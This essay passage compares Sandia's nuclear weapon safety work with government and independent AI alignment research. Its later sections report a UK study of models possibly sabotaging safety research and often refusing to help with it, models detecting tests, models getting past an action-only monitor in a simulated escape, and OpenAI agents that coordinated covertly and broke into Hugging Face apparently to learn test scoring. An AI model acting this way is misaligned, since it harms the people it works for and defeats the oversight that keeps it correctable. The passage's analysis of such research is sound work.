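Independence makes the limit of one in a million achievable. Engineers could show by analysis and testing that one strong link would fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, both will fail less than once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if a fire hot enough to defeat one link had a one-in-ten chance of also defeating the other, the combined risk would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

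### Sixteen years of warnings

The first weapon with the new system, a version of the B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. Thousands of older weapons did not have it. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, had warned in a letter that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft had safety problems serious enough that the government should refit or retire them. The response was "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified documents, published a redacted version of the history.

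Sandia's staff showed officials burned and crushed weapon parts. Some reacted angrily because they saw this as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. According to a tribute to Robert Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer who led the campaign, over 5,000 people received safety briefings. The watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) posted the tribute.

The armed services had some reasonable objections. Every added safety device is another part that might fail when a commander needs the weapon to work. Schlosser describes a Livermore device from the 1960s that made one type of submarine warhead so unreliable that the Navy had to replace them all. Refitting old weapons was also expensive, and serious accidents had become much rarer after 1968, when the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

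Official reviews in 1985 and 1988 criticized the delay. In 1990, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* made the problem public. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then took the weapon of greatest concern, the SRAM-A missile, off bombers on alert and made the removal permanent at the end of the year.

That December, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that only 52 percent of weapons had Sandia's system. The others did not meet the standard Walske had set 22 years earlier. New three-dimensional computer simulations had also shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than scientists had believed.

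The panel mainly blamed the way decisions reached senior officials. It proposed red teams for every weapon, with no members from that weapon's design team. The red teams could take disagreements directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if they could not be settled at a lower level. The directors of the weapons laboratories would also have direct access to the secretaries. In a dispute, the burden of proof would be on those who said the weapon was safe. By 1995, retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

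Much of this story comes from people who worked at Sandia, and the National Security Archive notes that a complete history would need more about the military commands and other agencies. Stevens wanted as many weapons specialists as possible to read his account, so he prepared a shorter version with a low classification, but DOE raised the classification to Secret. A cleared laboratory's safety lessons can therefore be hard to get even for people inside the system.

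### How far the comparison with AI goes

Sandia's work is good evidence that a weapons laboratory can do more than measure dangers. Its engineers found that the standard measurements were inadequate, ran experiments with uncertain outcomes, and built a new theory of safe design from what they learned. Their ordinary mission included making the weapon's electrical parts, so they had complete access to what they were studying. Walske's criteria also gave them a clear requirement from their customer.

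They were much less successful at getting others to act. Schlosser reports that Peurifoy refused to approve new bombs and warheads that lacked the safety devices, and they could not enter the stockpile without his approval. For weapons the military already had, Sandia could only try to persuade people. A laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in a government AI model would be in a similar position. It could insist on a repair if new models needed its approval before going into service, but otherwise it might spend years giving briefings about the flaw.

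The scientific part of the comparison is weaker. Unlike a fire, an AI model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Researchers also disagree about which behavior shows that a model has a bad aim, while everyone agrees on what counts as an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers had circuit diagrams of the weapons, but nobody designed the internal workings of a language model in that way, so researchers first have to find out what the parts do.

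Independent layers of protection are also harder to build for AI. A developer might use two AI systems to monitor a third and multiply their error rates, as Sandia did with its strong links. But if all three were trained on similar data, the monitors may miss the same things. The weak link is also difficult to copy. A nuclear weapon is in storage almost all the time, so little is lost if an accident disables it. An AI model is useful only while it is running, so a safeguard that often shut it down would meet the same resistance as an unreliable warhead.

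The fast turnover of AI models could help or hurt. Sandia needed about four years to develop its system, and several generations of models might be released and replaced in that time. But old models do not have to stay in service for decades, as old bombs did. If developers found a better training method, most users could have a model trained with it within about a year.

### The UK AI Security Institute

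Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, already does alignment research and publishes it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. The study tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

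Another AI model ran each test by playing the user and inventing the results of the assistant's commands. For example, the assistant might have to prepare training data to make a model less inclined to protect itself. In some versions, that model was the assistant itself. This gave it a possible motive to do the job badly. An automatic grader flagged some conversations as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, which hinders the user but is visible to them.

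Souly and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell they were being tested, using records of colleagues' work with Claude as examples of real use. When the simulated tasks were similar to that work, the models performed close to chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. They recognized the sabotage tests more easily. When answering without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in about 27 percent of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in about 13 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident that nobody would notice.

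These models are now old, but the institute has continued the work. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that recent models, when told to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

The British research shows that a government body with a culture of testing can study a model's aims. The institute's sabotage study required cooperation from developers, but no nuclear secrets or giant computer. The institute could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. It is also much better funded than CAISI.

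American state control could cut off this source of outside research, because the institute would be a foreign agency asking to see American secrets. Belfield's allied project would avoid that problem. Sharing also has a nuclear precedent. According to Weaver, nuclear-armed countries have exchanged some information on weapon safety under mutual defense agreements, such as the one between the United States and Britain.

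### METR and the OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

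A security tester would mainly want to know whether the agents could break into Hugging Face. METR also tried to find out why they broke in, which is an alignment question. The investigation took weeks, compared with 17 months for the Los Alamos biology study, though the two tasks were very different. METR published its findings, so other researchers could look for similar behavior in their own systems.

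An outside evaluator depends on the company for records of what its agents did, and that relationship can become difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

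| | Sandia from 1968 | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Parts of nuclear weapons | Companies' models, some before release | OpenAI's agents after an incident |
| Access | Complete, as designer of the parts | Depends on developers | Depends on the developer |
| Readers of the findings | Mostly cleared officials | The public | The public |
| Power to require changes | Could withhold approval of new weapons | None | None |

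Under state control, METR would lose its access unless the government cleared its staff. Officials could have a laboratory supply the secure computers and METR's researchers supply the knowledge of how to investigate a model. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR and the Commerce Department's testing center among the possible sources of experts for the project's board.

### When each outcome is likelier

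If the government took control gradually, the centers would probably keep doing security testing rather than take up alignment research. The companies would keep their alignment teams, agencies would continue to ask the centers about weapons and cyberattacks, and no single official would be responsible for a model's aims. Events in 2026 have been closer to this path than to a new Manhattan Project, so it is the more likely outcome for now. A centralized project with its own alignment teams would have a similar effect on the existing centers, although alignment research would go ahead within the project.

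The centers would be much more likely to take up alignment research if the government ran its frontier AI project as a national laboratory. An existing laboratory could also do it if DOE gave it money and a specific requirement, such as finding out whether a model hides abilities during tests. The laboratory would need permission to retrain the model and examine its internal workings, and it would probably have to bring in researchers from AI companies. Without that access, it would most likely produce another benchmark.

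A serious accident could quickly create demand for alignment research. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, and Walske issued his criteria less than two months later. That crash was public knowledge, but if a secret government model caused an accident inside a closed facility, Congress and the press might not hear of it. The managers who would have to order the research would also have the most reason to keep the accident quiet.
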